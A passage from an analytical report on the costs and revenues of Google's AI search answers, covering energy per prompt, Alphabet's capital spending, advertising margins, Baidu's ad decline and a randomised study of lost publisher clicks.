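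Grossman and colleagues suggest that AI Overviews are so sensitive to small changes in wording because they use a lightweight Gemini model with weaker reasoning, but their data offer little support for this. They ran the same test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a lightweight model, with its extended reasoning turned off, and its similarity score fell only from 0.52 to 0.50 when the wording changed. The score for AI Overviews fell to about the same level. Google may have reused some stored results when the wording was identical, which would make repeated searches look unusually consistent and any rewording look disruptive.

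Some errors would probably remain no matter how much a search engine spent. Xu and colleagues argue that current language models will always produce some unsupported claims, and they found that better sources did not reliably lead to better-supported answers. If the retrieved pages include a joke or an outdated figure, a larger model may be more likely to detect it, but nobody has measured how much more likely.

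A direct test would be to ask a cheap model and an expensive one the same questions, give both the same web pages, and count the errors. Google could easily do this. An outsider could do something similar in AI Mode by asking the same hard questions from a free account and from a subscriber's account set to Neon. Xu and colleagues searched without an account, so their 11.0 percent figure applies only to what people get without paying.

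## Total computing, energy and capital spending

Google has made each AI answer much cheaper to produce, yet its total computing for these answers has probably grown. The total is the product of four quantities:

Total computing = searches × coverage × tokens per answer × computing per token

Growth in queries can easily outweigh cuts in the cost of running a model. Google said in May 2026 that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch, which amounts to more than a 16-fold increase in a year. Google cut the unit cost of running Gemini by 78 percent over 2025. If AI Mode answers had become cheaper at that rate and stayed the same length, a year's growth in queries would still have multiplied their total cost by more than 3.5 (16 × 0.22).

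Soon after AI Overviews launched, Rama Ramakrishnan, a professor at MIT's business school, predicted that energy costs would probably rise because more searches would go through a language model, even though the cost per query seemed to be falling (Scientific American, *What Do Google's AI Answers Cost the Environment?*, 2024).

### More queries and longer ones

Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reported that Pichai told investors in October 2026 that year-on-year query growth was the highest in five years, and credited AI features. Pichai also said that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as ordinary ones, and that one in five used voice, images or documents. The ratio of lengths was the same in February, so the average search is getting longer mainly because AI Mode handles a larger share of searches.

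The extra words in a longer query cost almost nothing. If an ordinary query has four words and an AI Mode query has twelve, the difference is about ten tokens, or less than 0.002 cents at Gemini 4 Hydrogen's list price. Longer questions cost more because the system usually runs more searches, reads more pages and writes a longer answer. Attachments also add input tokens. A ten-page document with 3,000 characters per page adds about 7,500 tokens, which would cost 1.1 cents on Hydrogen, about five times as much as an entire short AI Overview on Flash-Lite.

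People also ask more questions. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said that daily AI Mode queries per user in the United States had doubled since launch and that a significant portion of queries led to a follow-up.

If an AI Overview takes 4,350 tokens and an AI Mode answer takes 22,300, as in the earlier cost examples, Google's nearly 7 billion AI Overviews a day would use roughly 21 billion tokens a minute, and its about 1.1 billion daily AI Mode queries would use another 17 billion. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google's model APIs, through which outside developers use its models, were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute. Search may therefore use more tokens than all those developers together, although smaller, cheaper models probably process many of its tokens.

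### How much energy one prompt uses

Google has published one detailed measurement of the energy its AI products use, which covers the Gemini app but not Search. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds.

Earlier researchers mostly ran a model on a few chips and measured the electricity those chips used. Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, measured the electricity used by the machines that serve the Gemini app, added the data centres' overhead, and divided the total by the number of prompts. They also counted the smaller models that classify and route prompts.

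| Where the energy goes | Watt-hours per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods or failures | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | |

The estimate would have been 0.10 watt-hours if it had counted only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. The study leaves out training, data storage, networks outside Google's data centres, and the user's device.

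The study cites two estimates for ChatGPT that are close to Google's figure. Epoch AI calculated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical prompt, and Altman gave an average of 0.34 without explaining how OpenAI had measured it. Other estimates are many times higher, but the agreement between these three makes it unlikely that Google's figure for a typical prompt is wrong by a factor of ten.

A bigger difficulty is that the reported median may be far below the mean. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. If 60 percent of prompts went to a small model averaging 0.24 watt-hours and 40 percent went to a reasoning model averaging 2 watt-hours, the median would be 0.24 watt-hours but the mean would be 0.94. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts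 would then miss three-quarters of the electricity. The researchers reasonably defend the median as a better guide to what a typical user does, but they don't report the mean, which is needed to calculate total energy use.

Using the median also affects the measured fall in energy use over time. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy of the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. The median must have been about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, well above the 3 watt-hours that Alex de Vries estimated for a ChatGPT prompt in 2023. If Google moved the median prompt from a large model to a small one, the median would have dropped at once, even if neither model had become more efficient. The switch would save Google electricity, but the drop would reveal little about the energy needed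 for an answer of constant quality.

The emissions figures can also be criticized for crediting Google with the clean energy it buys, which reduces its 2024 emissions from 345 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour to 94. Without that credit, emissions from the electricity for a median prompt would be nearly four times as high.

### A year of searches

If each of Google's roughly 5 trillion searches a year used 0.24 watt-hours for an AI answer, the total would be 1.2 terawatt-hours, equivalent to a constant 137 megawatts or so. Forecasts from 2023 implied about 30 terawatt-hours, based on De Vries's figure of 3 watt-hours per search and Patel and Ahmad's assumption of 10.1 trillion searches a year.

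| Searches with an AI answer | Energy per answer | Electricity a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 trillion, about half of Google's total | 0.24 Wh | 0.6 TWh |
| 5 trillion, every search | 0.24 Wh | 1.2 TWh |
| 5 trillion | 0.94 Wh, the mean in the example above | 4.7 TWh |
| 5 trillion | 3 Wh, de Vries | 15 TWh |
| 10.1 trillion, Patel and Ahmad | 3 Wh, de Vries | 30 TWh |

1.2 and 30 differ by a factor of 25. A factor of two comes from the lower search count, and the rest comes from the lower energy per answer.

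A Gemini prompt is only a stand-in for an AI Overview. An AI Overview uses extra energy to process passages from web pages, which many prompts to the Gemini app don't involve, but it uses less energy to generate its short answer. Elsworth and colleagues don't give the length of the median prompt, so nobody outside Google can adjust for these differences. AI Mode almost certainly uses more energy than a typical AI Overview. The measurement is also 18 months old, and Google has changed its models several times since.

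The study has no comparable figure for a keyword search either. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that generating text took about 30 times as much energy as extracting it from a source. That ratio compares two kinds of task, so it does not show how much more energy an AI Overview uses than the page of links below it.

### The electricity bill

At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 watt-hours of electricity costs about 0.002 cents. That would be about 1 percent of the 0.21 cents calculated earlier for a short AI Overview at Google's list prices. For 5 trillion answers a year, the electricity would cost about $96 million, compared with $10.5 billion for the answers at list prices.

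Google probably pays less than the list price, which would make electricity a larger share of its costs. A second check uses Patel and Ahmad's 2023 assumption that a GPU cost $1 an hour. If the GPU and its share of the server and cooling drew one kilowatt, the electricity would cost 8 cents an hour, or 8 percent of the total. Even if electricity cost twice as much, most of the money would still go on the chips, the machines around them and the buildings.

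Electricity can be hard to get even where it is cheap, and a data centre that cannot get a grid connection earns nothing. When an analyst asked Alphabet's executives in February 2026 what worried them most, Pichai named computing capacity and listed power, land and supply chains as the constraints. By the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet had signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started, according to Rijo.

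### Spending on data centres and chips

Alphabet's capital spending, the money it spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers, more than doubled in a year. Rijo (2026) gives the quarterly figures in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

| Quarter | Capital spending | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $24.0bn | +83% |
| Q4 2025 | $27.9bn | +95% |
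| Q1 2026 | $35.7bn | +107% |
| Q2 2026 | $44.9bn | +100% |
| Q3 2026 | $51.4bn | +114% |

Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet expects capital spending of $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. In February it had planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. The vast majority of its 2025 capital spending went to technical infrastructure, and of that about 60 percent went to servers and 40 percent to data centres and networking equipment.

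This spending reduces reported profit gradually, because accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years the company expects to use it. Each year's portion is called depreciation. If Alphabet bought $30 billion of servers and expected them to last six years, it would record a cost of $5 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's depreciation rose 49 percent, to $8.4 billion, while its capital spending rose 114 percent. Much of the cost of the new machines will therefore appear in later years' accounts.

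Capital spending immediately reduces free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates minus that spending. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $9.1 billion in the third, mainly because of heavy investment. In the third quarter, $17.4 billion of cash was also tied up in items such as unpaid customer bills and inventory. Without that, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares during the third quarter.

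No public figure shows how much of this spending is for search. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said at a conference that about half or just over half of the company's machine-learning computing in 2026 would go to Google Cloud, which rents computing to other businesses (Alphabet, 2026). The rest has to cover Search, YouTube, the Gemini app, Waymo's driverless cars and the training of new models.

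The accounts give a rough upper limit on what AI answers cost Google. Depreciation of $8.4 billion a quarter is about $33.5 billion a year. If half of it belonged to Cloud, about $17 billion would remain for everything else, including ordinary search. At list prices, AI Overviews and AI Mode would together add about 0.52 cents to the average search, or $26 billion a year. Google's own cost is therefore almost certainly well below $26 billion, either because its chips cost it much less than list prices suggest or because AI Mode answers are shorter and need fewer searches than the example assumed. The limit is loose because depreciation may not be split between Cloud and the rest in the same proportion as machine-learning computing, and because it excludes electricity and staff.

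### What the chips could have earned

When Google uses chips to generate AI answers in search, it gives up what those chips could have earned in another use, such as serving cloud customers. This opportunity cost does not appear in Google's accounts, but it can be larger than the costs that do.

Suppose a chip costs Google $1 an hour, including 8 cents of electricity, and can generate 1,000 answers in that time. Google Cloud's operating margin was 36.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut. At that margin, Google would sell that hour of computing for about $1.57.

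| Situation | Cost of an hour | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| The chip would otherwise sit idle | $0.08 | 0.008¢ |
| Average cost in the accounts | $1.00 | 0.100¢ |
| A cloud customer is waiting for the chip | Up to $1.57 | Up to 0.157¢ |

The last figure is a maximum because Google would also have had to pay for sales and support to win and keep the customer. The margin is also approximate because Google Cloud sells office software as well.

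The third row applies only if customers want more computing than Google can supply, and its executives have repeatedly said they do. Pichai said in February 2026 that he expected supply to constrain Google all year, and in July he said it still did. Ashkenazi told the March conference that Google had ended several consecutive quarters with more demand for its cloud services than it could supply. Cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, which makes the shortage believable, even though executives defending record spending have a reason to stress demand.

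Cloud's backlog, the value of signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered, was $514 billion in July 2026, up from $240 billion at the end of 2025. At the third quarter's rate of sales, delivering it would take more than four years. Rijo puts Alphabet's whole revenue backlog at $567.7 billion at the end of September. The backlog is weaker evidence of a shortage than the executives' statements, because a customer may have signed for computing it won't need until 2029.

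Google also has to be able to move chips from search to Cloud. Ashkenazi said that Alphabet mostly uses its own TPUs internally and moves capacity to where the company needs it, and she called this flexibility "incredibly important". Cloud also rents out TPUs, so many of the chips are interchangeable. But a customer whose software needs Nvidia's GPUs can't use a spare TPU, and search needs most of its chips during its busiest hours. At night, Google could use those chips for half-price batch jobs, so an answer generated at 3 a.m. has a lower opportunity cost than one generated at noon.

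The $26 billion a year at list prices overstates what Google gives up by using the chips for AI answers, because it would probably have to cut its prices to rent them all to cloud customers at once. If the planned $300 billion of spending on data centres in 2027 ends the shortage, the opportunity cost of using a chip for search will fall towards the $1 in the example. If Google builds too much, it could fall towards the 8 cents of electricity.

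## Advertising revenue and the margin on a search

Google can justify using a chip for search, whatever the chip could have earned elsewhere, if advertisers pay enough for the searches it answers. The gloomy predictions of 2023 assumed that they would not. The argument has three premises:

1. An AI answer costs much more than a keyword search.
2. Most searches will get an AI answer.
3. Revenue per query will not rise to match the extra cost.

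If all three are true, the margin on a search falls sharply. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the Financial Times in February 2023 that the gross margin of search would fall forever.

The first premise, that an AI answer costs more than a keyword search, looks true of AI Mode at list prices. It is doubtful for a short AI Overview, which costs about as much as the keyword search it accompanies. The second, that every search gets an AI answer, is true so far of roughly half of Google's searches. The third, that revenue per query stays the same, received the least attention in 2023. Patel and Ahmad's calculation kept revenue at 1.61 cents per query and changed only the cost.

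Google's revenue per query is now much higher than that. Dividing its 2025 search revenue of $224.5 billion by about 5 trillion searches gives 4.5 cents. The true figure is somewhat lower, because that revenue includes some ads outside search. If an average search earns 4 cents and costs 0.2 cents to compute, an AI answer that adds 0.3 cents cuts the margin from 3.8 cents to 3.5, or 8 percent. The margin would collapse only if an answer cost several cents or advertisers paid much less when one appeared.

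### Where the advertisements go

Google sells ads above, below and inside AI Overviews. The ads above and below work like ordinary search ads and still appear on many pages that have an AI Overview.

An ad inside the overview has to match both the query and the text of the answer. Someone who searches for "how to get red wine out of a carpet" has not asked to buy anything, so few businesses would have bid on the phrase. But the answer may recommend an enzyme cleaner, and a company that sells one can now advertise next to that recommendation. Google can therefore earn money from searches that used to carry no ads. It introduced these ads on phones in the United States in October 2024 and extended them to desktop computers in 2025.

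AI Mode has no list of ordinary results to place ads above. Google began testing ads below and inside AI Mode's answers in 2025, and added them in 10 more countries in the last week of October 2026, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). So for much of AI Mode's first 18 months, Google paid to generate answers for many users in countries where it sold no AI Mode ads.

### How a written answer changes the chance of a paid click

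An AI answer can cost a search engine more in lost ad clicks than in computing. If advertisers pay $1 a click and people click an ad on 4 percent of searches, the engine earns 4 cents per query. If AI answers cut that rate to 2 percent, it loses 2 cents per query, almost ten times the 0.21 cents that a short AI Overview costs at list prices.

A written answer can reduce clicks by giving people what they wanted. It can also reduce them by pushing some ads further down the page, where fewer people see them.

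The price of a click may rise at the same time, which can hide part of the loss. In the pizza auction described earlier, pizzeria A paid $1.67 a click for the top position and pizzeria B paid $1.00 for the second. Suppose 1,000 people search, A gets 60 clicks, and B gets 20. Google earns $120. If an AI answer leaves room for only one ad and A now gets 50 clicks, A still pays $1.67 a click because B is still bidding, and Google earns $84.

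| | Two ads | One ad beside an AI answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid clicks | 80 | 50 | −38% |
| Average cost per click | $1.50 | $1.67 | +11% |
| Revenue from 1,000 searches | $120 | $84 | −31% |

The average price rose only because the cheaper ad disappeared, so a rising cost per click is weak evidence that advertisers value AI answers.

The price per click could also rise because each click is worth more to the advertiser. A person who has read a comparison of three heat pumps and then clicks on one of them is more likely to buy than a person who clicked the first ad to find out what a heat pump is. If those clicks led to a sale twice as often, an advertiser could pay twice as much for each and be no worse off. At that price, Google could lose half its clicks without losing revenue. An AI Mode query also gives the advertiser more information. Instead of just "running shoes", a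 twelve-word question might mention flat feet, a budget and a first marathon.

### What Google has said about each product

Google repeatedly told investors in 2025 that searches with AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as searches without them, but it did not define the rate. The natural way to measure it would be to withhold AI Overviews from a random group of users and compare the advertising revenue from their searches with everyone else's.

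The claim is plausible, but Google has a lot of control over the result because it decides which searches get an AI Overview. If it mostly omits them from searches where an answer would displace valuable ads, the average rate will hold steady. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews appeared on far fewer shopping queries than general knowledge queries, which is consistent with this. A search for the capital of Mongolia earns nothing with or without an AI answer, so its rate is the same either way.

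Every query in AI Mode gets an AI answer, so Google can't choose which ones do. In October 2026 Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told analysts that AI Mode earned less than traditional search and that this was one reason search revenue had slowed. He did not say how much less, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026).

The two statements are consistent because they describe different products. But AI Overviews now lead into AI Mode, so a search can start in AI Overviews, where revenue is about the same, and end in AI Mode, where it is lower.

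### The third quarter of 2026

Schindler's remark came with results that disappointed investors. Alphabet's "Search & other" revenue was $63.35 billion, up 12 percent from $56.57 billion a year earlier (Alphabet, 2025). Growth had been 17 percent in the last quarter of 2025, 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 17 percent in the second.

Pichai said that the number of queries had grown at its fastest yearly rate in five years, but he did not give the rate. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether revenue per query rose or fell. Paid clicks rose 8 percent in the quarter, so the possibilities look like this:

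| If queries grew by | Revenue per query changed by | Paid clicks per query changed by |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | +4% | 0% |
| 12% | 0% | −4% |
| 16% | −3% | −7% |
| 20% | −7% | −10% |

If queries grew more than 8 percent, people clicked on fewer ads per search than a year earlier. If they grew more than 12 percent, Google also earned less per search. Both are likely, though the comparison is inexact because some of the clicks and revenue come from Gmail, Maps and Google Play.

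The slowdown came from the number of clicks, since cost per click rose 4 percent in both the third quarter and the first nine months of the year. Rijo reports from Alphabet's filing that paid clicks rose 11 percent over the nine months, which implies growth of 12 or 13 percent in the first half. Schindler also blamed currency movements, but these change how many dollars a click is worth and don't directly affect how many people click. The changes in advertisers' spending that he mentioned fit better, because an ad drops out of the auction when its campaign runs out of money.

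AI Mode is probably too small to explain the whole slowdown. It handled 6.8 percent of searches in October, according to Similarweb. If that share had doubled since the second quarter, the increase was 3.4 percent of searches. Even if all of these additional queries had replaced average keyword searches and earned nothing, search revenue would have been 3.4 percent lower, which is less than the 5-percentage-point fall in growth. If half of them were new, and all of them earned half as much as a keyword search, the effect on revenue would have been about zero. AI Mode could have reduced revenue more if it mainly replaced commercial searches, which earn far more than average.

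YouTube's slowdown is another reason to look for a broader cause. Its advertising revenue growth fell from 13 percent in the second quarter, the figure Pichai gave in July, to 9 percent in the third. Growth slowed nearly as much as it did in search, even though AI Mode has little to do with video advertising. Weaker demand from advertisers could account for both slowdowns.

Alphabet does not publish its profit from search. The closest available figure is its operating income outside Google Cloud, which was about $29.5 billion on revenue of $96.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 30 percent. A year earlier the margin was about 32 percent, or 36 percent without a $3.5 billion European fine. Compared with the 36 percent figure, the margin fell by roughly 5 points, and a $1.0 billion charge for two newer fines in the 2026 quarter explains only part of that. AI answers may have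 caused some of the fall, but the figures also include YouTube, Waymo and much of the cost of developing Gemini.

### The fall in the share price

Alphabet published these results after the stock market closed on 28 October. The next day its Class A shares fell 12.6 percent to $283.82, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004. Alphabet lost about $482 billion in market value.

Some news reports gave figures that don't match Alphabet's. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) put the stock's loss at half a billion dollars, which is too low by a factor of about a thousand. *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) gave net income of $26.17 billion, while Xinhua gave $26.47 billion. Both numbers come from Alphabet, but the lower one counts only the income available to holders of common stock,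 so it isn't comparable with the previous year's total of $34.98 billion. The reports agree on search revenue apart from rounding.

Investors received several pieces of bad news at once, so the fall in Alphabet's share price may not have been a reaction to AI Mode. Earnings were $2.12 a share, compared with forecasts of around $3.01. Huamani attributes 55 cents of the shortfall to losses on Alphabet's investments in other companies, which are unrelated to search. Total revenue missed the average forecast by only 0.3 percent.

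Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that Alphabet used up more cash than before because of its spending on data centres and chips. Investors were already worried that such spending across the industry would not pay off, and borrowing had become more expensive.

Search probably did matter to investors. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told Huamani that they "need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating" when they fear that AI is eating into the business. Others thought the market had overreacted. Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, told Marketplace that the weakness was temporary because Google had usually worked out how to make money from new features. A one-day price change reflects all the news in the report, so it can't show which of them is right.

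### How many new queries would make up the difference

An AI answer that earns less than a keyword search can still raise Google's profit if it brings in enough incremental queries, meaning searches that would not have happened otherwise. AI answers can also lower profit by replacing searches that would have earned more, which is called cannibalisation.

A simple model shows how they trade off. The inputs are illustrative: a keyword search earns 4 cents and costs 0.2 cents, and an AI answer adds 0.3 cents to the cost. When 100 keyword searches shift to AI answers, the break-even number of incremental queries is:

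Incremental queries per 100 that shift = 100 × (margin on a keyword search − margin on an AI answer) ÷ margin on an AI answer

A keyword search that earns 4 cents in advertising revenue has a margin of 3.8 cents. If an AI answer also earns 4 cents, its margin is 3.5 cents, or 0.3 cents less. Over 100 searches, the engine earns 30 cents less, and it would need about 9 additional queries at a margin of 3.5 cents each to make up the difference.

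If the AI answer earns only 2 cents, its margin is 1.5 cents. The engine then loses 2.3 cents on each search that shifts to an AI answer, or $2.30 on 100 searches, and needs about 153 additional queries to recover the loss.

Lost advertising revenue accounts for $2.00 of that $2.30, and inference for the other 30 cents. If inference were free, the requirement would fall only from 153 queries to 111, whereas closing the revenue gap would cut it to 9.

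| Revenue of an AI answer, compared with a keyword search | Adds 0.05¢ of cost | Adds 0.3¢ | Adds 1¢ | Adds 2¢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 9 | 36 | 111 |
| 90% | 13 | 23 | 58 | 171 |
| 75% | 38 | 52 | 111 | 375 |
| 50% | 117 | 153 | 375 | Never |
| 25% | 407 | 660 | Never | Never |

"Never" means that each AI answer loses money, so extra queries only add to the loss.

The two main results, 9 and 153, are not very sensitive to the 4-cent figure for revenue per keyword search. They would be 4 and 123 at 8 cents, and 20 and 260 at 2 cents. With revenue at 4 cents, paying a fifth of it to partners such as Apple would raise them to 11 and 173.

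Losing half the revenue costs an engine 2 cents a query, so inference reduces the margin more than the lost revenue does once it adds more than 2 cents per answer. At Google's list prices, the AI Mode answer priced earlier costs 2.8 cents on Flash-Lite and 6.3 cents on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both above that threshold. At 2.8 cents, an engine would need more than 270 incremental queries per 100 to offset the cost, even if AI answers earned as much as keyword searches. At 6.3 cents, every answer would lose money. Google's own cost is lower, but nobody outside the company knows whether it is below 2 cents. The lost revenue therefore clearly outweighs the cost of inference for AI Overviews, but only probably for AI Mode.

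Revenue also varies widely between searches, which an average doesn't show. Suppose 20 of the 100 searches are commercial and earn 20 cents each, while the other 80 earn nothing. The average is still 4 cents. If the engine shows AI answers on all 100 searches and they halve ad revenue, it loses $2.00 and spends 30 cents on inference. If it shows them only on the 80 non-commercial searches, it loses no revenue and spends 24 cents on inference.

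This gives Google a strong reason to steer shoppers away from AI Mode, at least until the ads there improve. On 30 October a user posted a screenshot of Google's search bar without the AI Mode button, which seems to fit that motive, but Rijo notes that Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce it and that Google has often moved the button before. Google also expanded AI Mode ads that same week, which suggests that it is trying to close the revenue gap rather than limit the product.

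### Whether the queries are really new

Google told investors in 2025 that its AI features were adding searches and that both total and commercial queries were growing, Search Engine Journal reported. In October 2026, Schindler went further, saying that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", in remarks quoted by TechSpot.

Google may not break even on AI Mode even if most of its queries are incremental. In the model, it needs 153 incremental queries for every 100 that shift, so 60 percent of AI Mode queries have to be incremental. If only just over half are, Google needs to earn at least 2.4 cents per AI Mode query to break even, or 60 percent as much as it earns from a keyword search. Schindler gave neither the share of incremental queries nor the difference in revenue between the two kinds of search, so his statement is compatible with a gain or a loss.

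Follow-up questions make the count of new queries harder to interpret. Suppose someone who used to type one search, click on an ad and buy a tent now asks AI Mode five questions before clicking on the same ad. Four of the five queries are incremental, so Google could truthfully say that 80 percent are new, but it would earn the same 4 cents. If the keyword search cost 0.2 cents and the five AI answers cost 2.5 cents, or 0.5 cents each including the searches behind them, Google's margin on the purchase would fall from 3.8 cents to 1.5.

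Revenue per query would drop by 80 percent in this example, which makes AI Mode look worse than it is, while the growth in queries makes it look better. The useful figure would be profit per person over several months, compared with a similar group without access to AI Mode. Google could measure this with a randomised experiment, but it has published no such comparison.

Incremental queries may also earn less than the ones they accompany. If the searches that shift earn 2 cents each but new queries earn only 1 cent, the break-even number rises from 153 to 460. Schindler argued that the opposite could eventually happen. He described many AI Mode queries as "upper funnel", a marketing term for people who are still deciding what they want. Reaching those people gives Google something new to sell, but advertisers usually pay less for their clicks than for clicks from people ready to buy, because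 fewer of them lead to a sale.

The comparison also depends on what people would have done without AI Mode. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told Marketplace that Google was "cannibalizing its own product" because somebody else would if it didn't. Google would have earned nothing from a question that a person would otherwise have taken to ChatGPT, so even a 1-cent query is a gain. The keyword searches of 2022 are the wrong baseline for such questions.

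### Baidu's falling advertising revenue

Baidu's advertising revenue fell in 2025 as the Chinese search engine quickly added AI answers across its results. The revenue figures below come from Baidu's quarterly results and compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Baidu also told investors how many of its mobile result pages contained AI-generated content.

| Quarter of 2025 | Online marketing revenue | Mobile result pages with AI content |
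|---|---|---|
| First | −6% | 35% in April |
| Second | −15% | 64% in July |
| Third | −18% | About 70% in October |

About a fifth of Baidu's result pages had AI content a year before the third quarter. If the number of searches stayed the same and the spread of AI content caused the whole 18 percent fall in advertising revenue, then under the model a page with AI content earned roughly two-thirds as much as a page without it.

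That estimate probably exaggerates the effect, because Baidu's advertising revenue was already shrinking. It fell 2 percent in the second quarter of 2024, 4 percent in the third and 7 percent in the fourth, when AI content was on only about a fifth of pages. If revenue would have fallen 7 percent in late 2025 anyway, a page with AI content earned a little more than three-quarters as much as one without.

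A weak Chinese economy also reduced advertisers' budgets at the time. Businesses moved some of their spending to video and social apps such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu, where many people now look for products. DeepSeek's chatbot became very popular in January 2025 and gave people another place to ask questions. If people left Baidu for chatbots, the number of searches fell, and the estimate wrongly includes that loss in the effect of AI answers as well.

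Baidu chose to accept lower revenue while it rebuilt its search product, and its managers said they had barely begun to sell advertising in AI answers. Google put ads around AI Overviews from the start, and its search revenue kept growing as the share of searches with AI Overviews rose to about two-fifths. The difference suggests that the loss of revenue depends heavily on whether a search engine has ads ready when it introduces AI answers. AI Mode is a test of this, because Google expanded it worldwide before it had ads in most countries.

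### Advertisements within a conversation

Selling ads in a conversation is harder than selling them beside a list of links. Someone discussing tents in AI Mode may ask, "Would the second one survive a storm?" No advertiser bids on that phrase. Google's software has to work out from the earlier questions that the person is choosing between two tents, then find advertisers who want to reach someone at that stage.

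In the United States, Google is introducing multi-turn ads, which can appear during longer AI Mode conversations, according to *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The tent example shows why Google wants them. Five AI answers cost 2.5 cents, so the conversation has to earn 6.3 cents to match the 3.8-cent margin on the keyword search it replaced. One ad click brings in 4 cents on average, which is not enough. A second chance to click, perhaps on an ad for a sleeping bag after the person has chosen a tent, could raise the revenue to as much as 8 cents and the margin to 5.5 cents.

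A search engine can match its old margin without showing an ad beside every answer. A five-question AI Mode conversation has to earn 6.3 cents, an average of 1.26 cents per query, which is less than a third of what a keyword search earns. The conversation has to earn more if it replaces several keyword searches. If it replaces three searches worth 4 cents each, the old margin was 11.4 cents, and the conversation would have to earn 13.9 cents to match it.

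Showing more ads is also risky because people may trust a written recommendation less if the company that wrote it is paid for clicks on the products beside it. An irrelevant ad is also harder to ignore in the middle of a conversation than at the edge of a page. Google's rivals face the same problem. OpenAI began testing ads below ChatGPT's answers in the United States in early 2026, so people who dislike ads in AI Mode may still see them if they switch to a free assistant.

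## Lost clicks and the websites that supply the answers

The formula for the cost of an answer includes tokens, extra searches and idle chips. It leaves out the web pages the model reads, because the search engine usually pays nothing for them.

Website owners let search engines copy their pages because the engines send them visitors, who may see ads or take out a subscription. In mid-2025 Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a website, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). An AI answer draws on the same pages, but its readers may have no reason to visit them.

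### A randomised test of AI Overviews

A zero-click search is one after which the user opens no result. These searches existed before AI answers, since a results page could already show a football score or the weather. It is hard to tell how many additional zero-click searches AI answers cause, because Google shows AI Overviews more often on questions than on other searches, and people may click less after a question anyway.

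Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, chose at random who saw AI Overviews. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had each install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual. More than 95 percent of these two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

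The extension also recorded which searches would have had an AI Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search in both groups.

| | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that trigger an AI Overview** | | |
| Clicks to websites per search, without ads | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Ad clicks per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Searches that don't** | | |
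| Clicks to websites per search, without ads | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

In one study, AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by 38 percent and made zero-click searches 33 percent more common. A June 2026 revision put the figures at 39.8 and 34.5 percent, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*. The study's two groups behaved almost identically on searches that don't trigger an overview, so the overviews almost certainly caused the difference.

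The loss across all searches is smaller because only 42 percent of them triggered an AI Overview. Counting both kinds of search, people clicked through to websites 0.52 times per search with AI Overviews and 0.64 times without, a fall of 19 percent.

The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80 percent of them appeared. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. Google chose where to place the overviews, so this doesn't prove that moving one down the page would restore the clicks.

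Ad clicks did not change, which fits Google's claim that searches with AI Overviews earn about as much as searches without them. But people clicked so few ads that the experiment could have missed a moderate fall. It was also too small to show whether AI Overviews bring in new searches. People who saw them made about 5 more searches in two weeks, on a base of 93, with a margin of error of about 17.

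People in both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5, and gave nearly the same scores for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the overviews reduce visits to websites without measurably improving search. The survey supports this conclusion, but an answer that saves someone ten seconds may be useful without changing how they rate two weeks of searching.

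The experiment covered only desktop computers and paid volunteers who browsed a lot. An AI Overview fills more of a phone's screen, so the loss of clicks could be larger on phones.

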